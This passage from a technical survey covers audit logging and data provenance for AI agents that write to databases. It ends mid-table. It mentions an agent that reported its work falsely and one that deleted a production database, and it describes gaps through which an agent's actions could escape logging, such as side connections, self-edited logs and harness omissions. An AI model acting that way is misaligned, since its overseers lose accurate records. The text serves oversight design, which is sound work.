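The decoded transaction then contains the message followed by the 40 updates. Postgres Weekly describes a program that stores such a message and attaches its content to every later change with the same transaction number. Run r-58 and tool call 7 would appear next to account 17's new discount.

Setting the first argument to "true" ties the message to the transaction, so a rollback removes both. With "false", the message stays in the log even if the transaction fails. If a harness sent one message of each kind, the auditor would also see the agent's abandoned attempts, but not the rows they touched.

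Freund expected the extra space to be insignificant unless a system runs very many tiny transactions. He thought the harder problem was writing the message only when a transaction changes data. Debezium's *Change event for a logical decoding message doesn't contain `transaction` field* reports that these messages lack the `transaction` field that ordinary changes can have. The log-reading program in Postgres Weekly instead takes the transaction number from another part of the event.

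The harness should add the label automatically, because a model that writes its own database commands might omit it or copy the label from an earlier run. An agent that has the database password could also start a script that opens its own connection, and the script's changes would have no label. An unlabelled change therefore doesn't prove that a person made it, especially where agents and employees share a login.

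A label in PostgreSQL's log also covers only PostgreSQL, but an agent may edit files and call a web service during the same task. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that every task should carry one identifier into every system it touches. It also calls for these identifiers to nest, because agents can start sub-agents. If a sub-agent of run r-58 had changed the discounts, the message could carry both the run's identifier and the sub-agent's, and an auditor could find either the sub-agent's changes alone or everything the whole run did.

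## Audit logs: who acted and under what authority

A label such as run r-58 connects a database change to an agent's task, but not to the person who ordered the task or the permission the agent had. That information belongs in an audit log, a company's record of who did what and when.

Other records can cover the same events as an audit log but have different purposes. A write-ahead log is for crash recovery, so the database normally discards old parts of it once nothing needs them. A debugging trace helps developers find faults in an agent. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that tracing tools assume a cooperative operator, because the company that produces the trace also reads it and can change it. An audit log may have to convince somebody who doesn't trust that company. Provenance is mainly about data, not actors. An audit log can show that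 the agent changed account 17's discount at 10:00, but provenance is needed to show that the 11:00 invoice used the new value.

### The fields of an entry

For the agent's update at 10:00, a useful entry would contain at least these fields:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | Discount agent, version 2.3 |
| Run | r-58, tool call 7 |
| Responsible person | The sales manager who started the run |
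| Authority or approval | Approval a-12, valid until 11:00 |
| Tool | Database update |
| Arguments | Discount 15, and the 40 account numbers |
| Target | The accounts table in the live database |
| Outcome | Committed, 40 records changed |
| Time | Requested at 10:00:00, finished at 10:00:01 |

If the log omitted the arguments, an auditor would learn only that the agent had used the database. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that permission to reach a payments service doesn't determine which payments an agent may make, and the same applies to discounts. The target should include the environment, since the PocketOS agent apparently thought it was deleting something in staging. The outcome should come from the database's response, because an agent's report can be false, as the Replit agent's was.

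Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and the provider may prohibit customers from logging it. Their entries therefore show which action the model proposed, but not why it included six wrong accounts.

The approval field is the hardest to get right. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of certain emails in advance. Its agent emails a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat interface. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the approval server's log contains no approval for that recipient and attachment. Zhao counts the email as a violation, provided the server's log is complete, because the click proves only that somebody using that account confirmed something.

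An approval tied to exact arguments can also help with repairs. Suppose the sales manager had approved a list of 34 account numbers. Comparing that list with the log entry would reveal the six wrong discounts, which no change history could do. If the manager had approved only "the discount update", the approval would cover all 40 changes and the auditor would have to find the six some other way.

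The log should also show how many times an agent has used an approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) warns that an agent that retries a task or resumes it after a crash may repeat an approved action. If the agent's command had been "add 10" instead of "set to 15", a retry would have raised the discounts to 25%. The paper also cites a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic policy checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps, and the checker flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

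### When an agent and a clerk share an account

Suppose the agent and the clerk both work through the company's sales application, which connects to the database through one service account, `crm_app`. The database log then shows `crm_app` at both 10:00 and 10:10. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) states that services often log an agent's calls in the same way as calls the user made directly.

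The clerk made the second change, but the auditor can't prove that from the harness's log, which shows a tool call at 10:00 and none at 10:10. In Zhao's example, a mail gateway shows four emails from an account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness doesn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao treats the question as undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent the email.

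The simplest remedy is to give the agent a separate login, but the log would still omit the person it acts for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues against treating agents as service accounts, because such accounts tend to have long-lived passwords and standing permissions that nobody reviews. It recommends giving each agent its own short-lived identity and a token that names the person, the task, the permitted tools and actions, and an expiry time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* adds that the JSON Web Token, a common format, already has a field for the party acting on someone else's behalf. A gateway in front of the database could check the token and log both the agent and the sales manager.

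If the manager's agent passes the task to a sub-agent, the log should name the manager and both agents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, writes that existing authorization software typically keeps only the most recent caller, in this case the sub-agent.

### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own audit log can damage it, perhaps while freeing disk space or cleaning up after a failed task. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep the log and the active approvals in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. This also protects both records during a rollback, which removes the later part of the agent's session history.

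This doesn't help if the harness writes something false or leaves something out. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness was the only writer of the record. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second vendor's model agreed on 15 of the 16. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues made a harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The harness protected its record with a hash chain, which detects later changes. The chain passed verification all 28 times because nobody had altered the records after the harness wrote them.

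Ordinary harnesses also lose information. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepted one tool call per reply. If the model sent more than one, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections of this kind and one other left gaps in 19 of 28 runs in one set, so an auditor couldn't tell what the agent had tried to do at those points.

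Comparing a log with a second record detects alterations more reliably than reading the log carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, two AI models flagged only 49% of the altered copies. A third flagged 85%, but also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. They also tested a second log, kept outside the harness at the points where it exchanged messages with the model and the environment. Comparing the two logs in both directions caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The alterations were artificial, so the detection rate for accidental gaps may differ.

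The database already keeps a row history, which could serve as a second log for the company's accounts table. If the row history contains a change that the harness's log lacks, the harness omitted something or another user made the change. If the harness's log contains an update that the row history lacks, the update failed or never took place. The comparison works only if the agent has its own login. Otherwise, the clerk's correction would look like an omission from the harness's log.

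Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose this kind of cross-checking across companies. The user's software, the agent and the outside service would each record their part of an interaction under a shared identifier, and the service would log the request it received rather than the agent's description of it. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that the design doesn't work if the service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

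### A hash chain with three entries

A hash is a short code that a program computes from data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters, while the common SHA-256 method produces 64.

| Entry | Content | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
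| 1 | Run r-58 starts for the sales manager | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Tool call 7 raises 40 discounts from 5 to 15 | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Run r-58 ends | b940 | 2fd8 |

Suppose somebody changes "40 discounts" to "34 discounts" in entry 2. The entry's hash becomes, say, 51aa, while entry 3 still contains b940, so the edit can be detected. Deleting entry 2 can be detected too, because entry 3 would then follow an entry whose hash is 7c1e instead of b940. Swapping entries 2 and 3 also breaks the links.

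Deleting entry 3 leaves no trace, since no later entry contains its hash. Someone who controls the whole log can also edit entry 2 and recompute everything after it, which produces a new, valid chain. If the agent made a second update that the harness never logged, the three entries still verify.

Digital signatures help protect an audit log against intruders. The recorder signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the secret key cannot replace an entry with a validly signed false one, but a dishonest company that holds the key can.

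An outside anchor makes it harder for the company to rewrite its log undetected. At 10:05, the company could deposit the latest hash, 2fd8, with a timestamping service or in a public log. If it later rewrote entry 2, the chain would end in a different hash. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system for agents, only such an anchor can expose a privileged user who rewrites the entire log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly warns that others must still trust a company that runs its own append-only log. The anchor covers only what the company logged before the deposit, and it can't correct false entries or supply missing ones.

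Zhao proves a general version of this limit. If the agent and its operators wrote all the records, those records can be identical whether the agent obeyed a policy throughout or also committed a violation that nobody logged. No reliable method can therefore confirm from them that every action complied. One authenticated violation is enough to disprove full compliance, although proving that an approval was missing also requires a complete log of approvals.

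### Testing the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested a recorder that combines these protections. Each entry records the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources and environment the agent used, the versions of its code, and any delegation from another agent. The recorder chains the entries and groups every 100 into a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that can prove an entry belongs to a batch without revealing the other entries. It then writes one hash per batch to a public blockchain.

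The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. They also tested forks, in which a company shows different versions of a log to different people.

| Tampering | Detected by the hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With the blockchain anchor as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
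| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain's misses were all at the last entry, as in the example above, and there were no false alarms. The design almost entirely determines these outcomes, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly. The test is weaker evidence about real attacks, where an intruder might also reach the stored batch hashes or stop the recorder. The log is also not guaranteed to be complete, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry.

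The protections and extra fields added little overhead, roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per entry on top of the 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The paper's summary describes the full system as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but its measurements show that these are totals. About one entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder prepared and signed a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. Most of the data was synthetic, and the check on real coding runs covered only 38 events.

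At the fees assumed, anchoring 100,000 entries would cost an estimated $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit. They recommend a public blockchain only where the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral third party.

In one test, a keyword search for policy checks in a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the separate policy field returned just that one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so investigators would probably see a smaller benefit. Still, the result is a good reason to give the approval and the target their own fields instead of putting them in a sentence.

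### What the law requires

Laws differ on whether a company's logs must preserve the values that a change replaced, and Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require it. The article requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers (Article 19) and organisations that use the system (Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. High-risk uses include employment, education and access to essential services, so an agent that sets trade discounts probably isn't covered.

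These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that an amending regulation of July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI inside regulated products is now 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems already on the market before their start date must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

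The US rule 21 CFR 11.10(e) covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration requires, for example from makers of drugs and medical devices. It requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of entries and actions that create, modify or delete records. Changes must not obscure a record's earlier contents.

Since a 2022 amendment, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission has let brokers keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase or with a complete time-stamped audit trail. The trail must cover every modification or deletion of a record or any part of it, identify the individual responsible where applicable, and allow the broker to re-create the original.

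| Rule | Must earlier values survive? | Minimum retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | No, only events | Generally six months |
| 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Yes | As long as the record itself |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Yes | As long as the record itself |

If either US rule covered the accounts table, the company would have to preserve the old discount of 5%, not just a list of the 40 changed account numbers. None of these provisions explicitly requires a company to record which instruction or document led an agent to make a change.

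Preserving old values can conflict with privacy law. After the clerk's correction, the log may still contain the customer's old phone number, and the customer may have a right to its deletion. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decisions, so an auditor can still verify the chain. The auditor could prove that a change took place but could not recover the old value. A company that must preserve earlier values would have to decide which duty takes priority before erasing anything.

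### An Internet-Draft for agents

The AI Act doesn't prescribe a log format, and Zhao found in September 2026 that an international and a European standard on AI logging were both still unfinished. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for agents. Its August version has 12 mandatory fields. Eight of them identify the entry, the agent, the agent's version and the session, and give the time and the action's type, details and outcome. The other four record how thoroughly the agent's identity was verified, the previous entry's identifier and hash, and whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action.

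The last field matters because an entry written afterwards cannot prove that anyone checked the action beforehand. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires an entry before every change to outside data and expects another with the result. Auditors have to read the two together, since "success" in the earlier entry means only that the action was allowed to proceed. Sharif recommends that a separate component write the log for agents whose identity an authority has verified.

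For an auditor of the accounts table, the format has gaps. It has no mandatory field for the responsible person or the approval. It records the tool's arguments only as a hash, so a company that wants the originals must store them elsewhere. With the hash alone, an auditor could test a guess about which 40 accounts the agent changed but could not read the list. The hash also doesn't always keep the arguments private. For an update to a single account, somebody who knew the format could find them in a moment by trying all 1,000 accounts with every whole-number discount, about 100,000 combinations.

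The August version of Sharif's account still gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk logging duties, although the postponement had appeared in July. It also places the six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, listed the March version of Sharif's document as an individual draft outside its publication streams. Individuals can submit such drafts, which are not standards and expire after six months unless somebody updates them. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture has the same status. IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) shows that a working group on the subject was still only a proposal in late May. A company can use helpful fields from these drafts, but it cannot claim that this makes its log compliant with an IETF standard.

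### Attribution and responsibility

Even a perfect log would show only that run r-58 changed the six wrong discounts under the sales manager's approval, not whether the manager is to blame. The manager may have approved a vague request, a developer may have given the agent an outdated discount policy, or the company may have decided that nobody needed to check the list. Zhao stresses that an approval log doesn't show what the approver understood and that finding a policy violation doesn't settle legal responsibility.

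*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its method assigns each call to the delegation under which the agent made it, but does not identify the cause of unusual behaviour, which could be a poor instruction or an attack. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the share of actions for which a log contains the full chain of responsibility. An investigator can use this chain to find out whom to question, but still has to decide how much each person contributed.

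The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes assigning responsibility by tracing the key that authorized an action through the chain of delegation to a legal entity and the person behind it. Courts would then not have to decide whether two runs were "the same" agent. This approach works best when each key permits only what its owner intended. In the PocketOS case, tracing the key would lead back to PocketOS but would not account for Railway's decision to let a token for domain names delete a production database.

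## Provenance polynomials for query results

Audit logs, write-ahead logs and row histories don't show which invoices used the new discounts. Database researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s. They usually annotate each record in a query's result to identify the input records it was derived from. The annotation can be a list of those records or, in its most informative form, an algebraic expression called a provenance polynomial.

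### Four kinds of provenance

Suppose account 17 has two orders, one for $600 and one for $400. Call the account's record *a* and the two orders *o1* and *o2*. The following query lists the discount of every account that has an order:

```
SELECT DISTINCT accounts.account, accounts.discount
FROM accounts JOIN orders
  ON orders.account = accounts.account;
```

The join pairs each account with each of its orders, so account 17 comes up twice. DISTINCT then merges the duplicates into one result, account 17 with a discount of 15%. Researchers distinguish four kinds of provenance for such a result:

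| Kind | Content | For account 17's result | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lineage | All the records that contributed | {a, o1, o2} | Record |
| Why-provenance | Each set of records that was enough to produce the result | {a, o1} and {a, o2} | Record |
| How-provenance | The same sets, and how often the query used each record and each set | a·o1 + a·o2 | Record |
| Where-provenance | The field that each value came from | 15% came from the discount field of a | Field |

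Lineage is a flat list, so it doesn't show that the result requires *a* but not *o1*. It is still enough for many purposes. Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (*PUG*, 2018) prefer lineage when a user only wants to know which sources an answer came from, because simpler kinds of provenance are easier to interpret and take less computation.

Why-provenance does show that either order is enough, and the polynomial adds nothing to it for this query. The polynomial and why-provenance differ when a query uses the same record more than once. If the company combined a list of accounts with open orders and a list of accounts with orders above $500, and both orders were open, *o1* would qualify twice and the polynomial would be 2·a·o1 + a·o2. The why-provenance would stay the same. *Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016) gives an example with a table of border crossings, in which one trip goes from Argentina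 to Brazil twice. The polynomial contains the square of that crossing's record, while the why-provenance lists the crossing once.

The terminology can be confusing because *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007), which introduced the polynomials, uses "why-provenance" for what most later papers call lineage.

### Annotations that add and multiply

Green and colleagues noticed that several kinds of database already calculated with annotations in nearly the same way. Some annotated each record with its number of copies, others with a logical condition or a probabilistic event. They all used one operation to combine the annotations of records that a query used together, and another to combine the annotations for alternative ways to reach the same result.

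They generalised this by letting every record carry an annotation from some set K, with 0 for records that are absent. A query then calculates the annotations of its results by these rules:

- **Join:** multiply the annotations of the two records.
- **Union:** add the annotations that a record has in the two tables.
- **Projection** (dropping some fields): add the annotations of all records that become identical.
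- **Selection** (keeping records that meet a condition): multiply by 1 if the record meets the condition and by 0 if it doesn't.

In the example, the join produces one pair with the annotation a·o1 and another with a·o2. Dropping the order fields makes the pairs identical, so the query adds their annotations and gets a·o1 + a·o2.

The operations on K must obey certain laws because databases routinely rearrange queries to run them faster. For instance, a database may join a table to two others separately instead of to their union. The annotations should be the same in both cases, which requires a·(b + c) to equal a·b + a·c. Green and colleagues proved that the standard rearrangements are valid exactly when K is a commutative semiring. This means that addition and multiplication are associative and commutative, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing,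 and anything multiplied by 0 is 0, but K need not have subtraction or division.

One such semiring is N[X], the polynomials with natural-number coefficients whose variables X are the identifiers of the input records. It is the most general annotation for positive queries, which use only the four operations above and field renaming. Calculations in N[X] use only the laws that hold in every commutative semiring. A semiring of true and false values, for example, has the extra law that x + x equals x, which loses the number of derivations. N[X] keeps 2x distinct from x, and a user who doesn't need the difference can drop it later.

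Formally, let v assign a value in some semiring K to each record's identifier. There is exactly one way to extend v to all polynomials that preserves 0, 1, sums and products, and Green and colleagues call it Eval_v. If R is a table with annotations in K, and R̄ is the same table with each record annotated by its own identifier, then every positive query q satisfies

q(R) = Eval_v(q(R̄)).

A company can run the query once, store the polynomials and substitute values later, and it will get the same annotations as if it had used those values from the start. Green and colleagues check this on a result with the polynomial 2r² + rs. With five copies of r and one of s, the polynomial gives 55, which is the number of copies the query returns when run on the duplicated data.

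### Evaluating a·o1 + a·o2

The simplest substitution sets a variable to 0, which represents deleting its record. Setting *a* to 0 gives 0·o1 + 0·o2 = 0, so the result disappears without the account record. Setting *o1* to 0 leaves a·o2, so the second order is enough to keep the result. An auditor can therefore test the effect of removing a record without running the query again.

Other semirings suit other purposes:

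| Semiring | Addition and multiplication | Values | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean | "Or" and "and" | a and o2 true, o1 false | (true and false) or (true and true) = true |
| Counting | Ordinary addition and multiplication | 1 for every record | 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 |
| Trust | Maximum and minimum | a 0.4, o1 0.9, o2 0.7 | max(0.4, 0.4) = 0.4 |

The Boolean result means account 17 still appears in the list. The counting result means it would appear twice if the query did not merge duplicates. The company has to choose its own trust scores. The 0.4 could be its score for records that an agent changed and nobody has checked. The result is no more trustworthy than the account record, however reliable the orders are. If someone verifies the record and raises its score to 1, the result's score rises to 0.9, the score of the more trusted order.

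Trust scores can also be combined by multiplying them within each combination, instead of taking the minimum, and then taking the maximum across combinations. This is also a semiring, and it gives the original result a score of 0.36 instead of 0.4. The algebra doesn't determine which method is better. If the scores are independent probabilities that each record is right, the probability that *a* and at least one order are right is 0.4 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.388, which neither method gives. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) calculates such probabilities from the provenance, but the problem is intractable in general, and the software ran out of memory on some test queries.

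A program that reads polynomials should also treat equal polynomials the same, however they are written. Summers (2026) notes in *Data Flow Control* that a database may produce either t1·s1 + t1·s2 or the equivalent t1·(s1 + s2) for the same result, depending on the order in which it runs the steps. A rule that counts variable occurrences gives four for the first form and three for the second. Expanding every polynomial into a sum of products before applying such a rule avoids the problem.

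### From 200 invoices to 6

Suppose the billing job creates the invoices with a single SQL query that joins accounts to orders. The invoice for account 17 then has the annotation a·o1 + a·o2, where a is the account record and o1 and o2 are its orders. The annotations of the other 199 invoices have the same form, each with its own account record and orders. The number of invoices the auditor has to examine depends on the level of the lineage and on what else the auditor knows.

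| What the auditor knows | Invoices to examine |
| --- | --- |
| The job calculated the invoices table from the accounts table | 200 |
| Which account record each invoice used, and which 40 records the agent changed | 40 |
| The same, and which 6 discounts are wrong | 6 |

Table-level lineage contains only one link, from accounts to invoices, so a change to any account could have affected any invoice. Record-level lineage lets the auditor rule out 160 invoices, leaving 40. With polynomials, the auditor can set the variables for the 40 accounts the agent changed to 0 and see which invoices disappear. These are the same 40 invoices that record-level lineage identifies, because no invoice can exist without its account record.

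Narrowing the 40 to 6 still takes outside information, such as the discount policy, because the polynomials have the same form whether a discount is right or wrong.

Polynomials become more useful when a result has several independent sources. Suppose the company also keeps a list of customers to invite to an event, and a customer qualifies through either an account or a signed contract. If an agent created a false account for a customer who has a genuine contract, the lineage of the invitation would include the false account, but the polynomial would show that the invitation is still justified without it. Green and colleagues make the same point with two results that have the same lineage, {r, s}, but different polynomials, 2s² + rs and 2r² + rs. If s is false, the first result disappears and the second remains.

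Record-level lineage narrows the search only if each result depends on few records. If every invoice also printed the average discount of all customers, every invoice would depend on all 1,000 accounts, and the auditor would again have 200 candidates to check.

### The clerk's phone number

By 11:00, both the agent and the clerk had changed account 17's record. Record-level provenance has one variable, *a*, for the whole record, so an auditor looking for changes that influenced invoice 17 finds both changes, even though the new phone number did not affect the total.

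At field level, the total depends on the discount and the two order amounts. The query also compared account numbers to match the orders to the account. It never read the phone number, so the clerk's edit is not part of the total's provenance. *Provenance Traces* (Cheney, Acar and Ahmed, 2008) shows the same effect with a query that selects only field B from a small table. When field A is traced forward through the query, nothing in the result depends on it. If the invoice printed the phone number, the clerk's edit would influence that part of the invoice, but not the total.

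Field-level provenance needs a different method. Cheney and colleagues note that where-provenance is not an instance of the semiring model. The original form of where-provenance also covers only values that a query copies unchanged. The $850 on invoice 17 was calculated, so its where-provenance would be empty under that definition.

Müller, Dietrich and Grust (2018), in *You Say 'What', I Hear 'Where' and 'Why'*, extend the idea to values that a query transforms. Their method runs the query in two phases:

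1. **Logging.** The database runs the query normally and logs its decisions, such as the fact that it matched account 17 to *o1* and *o2*.
2. **Replaying.** The database runs a second version of the query in which each value is replaced by a set of field identifiers. Where the original multiplied an order amount by a factor based on the discount, the second version merges their two sets. It takes the matches from the log, because it no longer has the account numbers to compare.

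For the total on invoice 17, the second phase would produce the discount field of *a* and the amount fields of *o1* and *o2*. Müller and colleagues' method can also include the fields that the query inspected only to decide whether a result belongs in the output, which here are the account numbers. They call these fields why-provenance, again departing from the term's usual meaning.

This works because the calculation happens inside the database. If the billing job loaded whole account records and worked out the totals in its own code, the database could show only that it had sent the phone number along with everything else.

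### Totals, exclusions and loops

An invoice total is a sum over orders, and aggregates such as sums, counts and minimums don't fit the original framework. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) uses the example of a table of salaries by department. Deleting an employee changes the department's total, so annotations on whole records would need a separate version of the result for each combination of employees who might remain. A sum over 30 records could require more than a billion versions.

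Amsterdamer and colleagues instead annotate the values inside the sum. With the 15% discount, the two orders on invoice 17 cost $510 and $340, and the total becomes

(a·o1)⊗510 + (a·o2)⊗340.

The symbol ⊗ attaches an amount to the polynomial for the records behind it. The total is $850 with every variable set to 1, and changing *o1* to 0 reduces it to $340. The expression grows only moderately with the data and follows the same substitution rule as ordinary polynomials.

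However, the expression doesn't give the correct total of $950. The amounts of $510 and $340 already include the wrong discount, and setting the variables to 0 or 1 can't change them to $570 and $380. The auditor can use the provenance to find the invoice but has to recalculate it with a discount of 5%. A separate extension adds annotations that distinguish a record's state before an update from its state after it.

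Conditions on totals complicate the annotations further. If the company sent only invoices above $500, the annotation would have to include the unevaluated comparison "(a·o1)⊗510 + (a·o2)⊗340 is greater than 500". Setting *o1* to 0 would make the comparison false, and the invoice would disappear.

Queries that exclude records, such as a billing job that skips all accounts on a payment-hold list, have no single accepted treatment. A polynomial has no subtraction to express the exclusion. One proposal adds an operation called monus, which for counts is subtraction that stops at 0. If a record appears three times in the first table and once in the second, monus leaves two copies. The definition by Amsterdamer and colleagues removes all three because the record appears at least once in the second table. They called their definition "probably not the last word" on the subject. According to Summers,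 later work showed that no one way of modelling difference is the most expressive, so the choice depends on the application.

Missing results are also a problem, because they leave no record to carry an annotation. Suppose the company emailed a voucher at noon to every customer with a discount below 10%. The agent's error would have kept the customer behind account 17 from getting one, but there would be no voucher record to annotate. Lee and colleagues handle such cases by listing every way the missing result could have been produced and why each one failed. In their example, a query looks for cities that a traveller can reach with exactly one change of train but not directly. To explain why New York is missing from the destinations for Seattle, their system shows that the route fails through each of the four cities in the database. The number of failed routes can grow quickly with the data,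 so the system computes only the part of the explanation that a user asks about.

Recursive queries, which build on their own results, may have infinitely many derivations. For example, if customers 3 and 17 referred each other, a chain of referrals could go around the loop any number of times. Green and colleagues extend their polynomials to infinite series for such queries. Müller and colleagues handle recursion in ordinary SQL, but they collect only the fields that one run of the query used, not every possible derivation. Window functions, such as running totals, have no generally accepted treatment in polynomials.

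### How databases capture provenance, and what it costs

Most systems rewrite the user's query so that the database calculates the annotations along with the result. Perm, an early research system for PostgreSQL, puts the contributing input records in extra columns and repeats the result once for each record, so an invoice based on 50 orders would appear 50 times. Its successor, GProM, works with several databases.

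ProvSQL, the open-source PostgreSQL extension that Sen and colleagues describe, stores polynomials more compactly. It gives each record in a tracked table an identifier. When a query uses that table, ProvSQL rewrites the query just before PostgreSQL plans it, so that each result also gets an identifier. A separate structure, the provenance circuit, records the operation and earlier identifiers that produced each result, so many results can share one part of a calculation. An early version kept the circuit in a database table, which caused conflicts between simultaneous queries. The current version uses append-only files outside the database. If ProvSQL can't track a query, it returns an error instead of incomplete provenance.

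Sen and colleagues measured the overhead of provenance tracking with queries based on TPC-H, a standard benchmark of 22 analytical queries over sales data. Overall, queries took about two to three times as long with provenance as without, and the ratio stayed nearly constant as the database grew from 1 to 10 gigabytes. Two of the benchmark's own queries slowed down more, but by less than a factor of four. Another, with eight aggregates over the largest table, ran out of memory on databases larger than 2 gigabytes. One query had no overhead at one database size because PostgreSQL happened to choose a faster plan for the rewritten query.

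Pintor, Costa and Moreira (2025), in *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting*, tested ProvSQL, Perm, GProM and their own system, DataProv, on all 22 benchmark queries. ProvSQL could run only six of them unchanged and was the slowest on those. Sen and colleagues found ProvSQL faster than GProM. Each team found that its own system compared well, but the tests also differed. The six queries all contain aggregates, and Perm and GProM do less work on them because they don't record how an aggregate was calculated. Sen and colleagues compared ProvSQL with GProM on queries without aggregates.

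Pintor and colleagues generally found little overhead for queries without nested queries, except in ProvSQL. Overhead was much less predictable for nested queries. Perm exceeded the ten-minute limit on several of them, even on a 100-megabyte database. DataProv writes its polynomials as text, and for one query on the 1-gigabyte database the text exceeded PostgreSQL's 1-gigabyte limit for a single value. Keeping the ordinary totals next to the symbolic ones helped because the database could then discard records that failed a condition. Two queries finished on the larger database only with this change.

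Tracking provenance at field level slows queries more. In the tests by Müller and colleagues, also on TPC-H, queries took on average 4.6 times as long as normal, or 9.0 times when tracking included fields that the query only inspected. At record level, they took on average 5.1 times as long, compared with 18.9 times for Perm. On average, each value in a result depended on about 10,000 input fields, and each result record on about 2,500 input records. One total depended on about 4.5 million fields. Tracking an invoice that depends on one account and two orders should take far less computation, although none of these studies tested a job like that.

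Some reported slowdowns are much larger. Summers, citing Müller and colleagues, says that capturing provenance causes a slowdown of between 20% and 10,000 times. The averages that Müller and colleagues report are far below the upper end, so the range probably comes from their charts of individual queries. Those charts include Perm, which failed to finish three queries within four hours. The 10,000 figure is best read as an extreme case for an older system on complex analytical queries.

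In Summers's own measurements, the overhead also depended heavily on the query. In the DuckDB database, capturing provenance by rewriting made two queries with very large annotated results 2,000% to 75,000% slower, the latter roughly 750 times the normal running time. The overhead was barely measurable on a query that only joined two tables. Building the capture into the database engine made two other queries 300% to 700% slower. Summers presents this overhead as a reason to enforce data policies without storing provenance.

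A company can limit the overhead by tracking only the tables and queries that matter, such as those behind its invoices. ProvSQL tracks only the tables the user selects. According to ProvSQL's *Where-Provenance*, its field-level tracking is off by default and slows every query when on. If tracking was off at 11:00, the company can still rerun the billing query on the old data with tracking on.

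## Provenance of updates and transactions

The polynomial a·o1 + a·o2 links account 17's invoice to the account's record, but it doesn't show how that record came to contain 15%. An agent that only runs queries leaves the tables unchanged, so this doesn't matter. For an agent that writes to the tables, an auditor needs provenance for a sequence of insertions, deletions and modifications.

There are two main ways to get the provenance of updates and transactions. The database can extend a record's annotation every time a transaction touches the record, or an auditor can use reenactment to reconstruct the provenance afterwards from logs and old versions. With either method, the auditor can also work out what the database would contain if a past transaction had never run.

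### Annotating one discount change

Bourhis, Deutch and Moskovitch (2020), in *Equivalence-Invariant Algebraic Provenance for Hyperplane Update Queries*, give each transaction its own variable, just as each record has one. They treat every combination of field values as a separate version, so account 17 at 5% and account 17 at 15% have separate annotations. If a version has the annotation x before transaction p, the rules are:

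| What p does | Annotation of the old version | Annotation of the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
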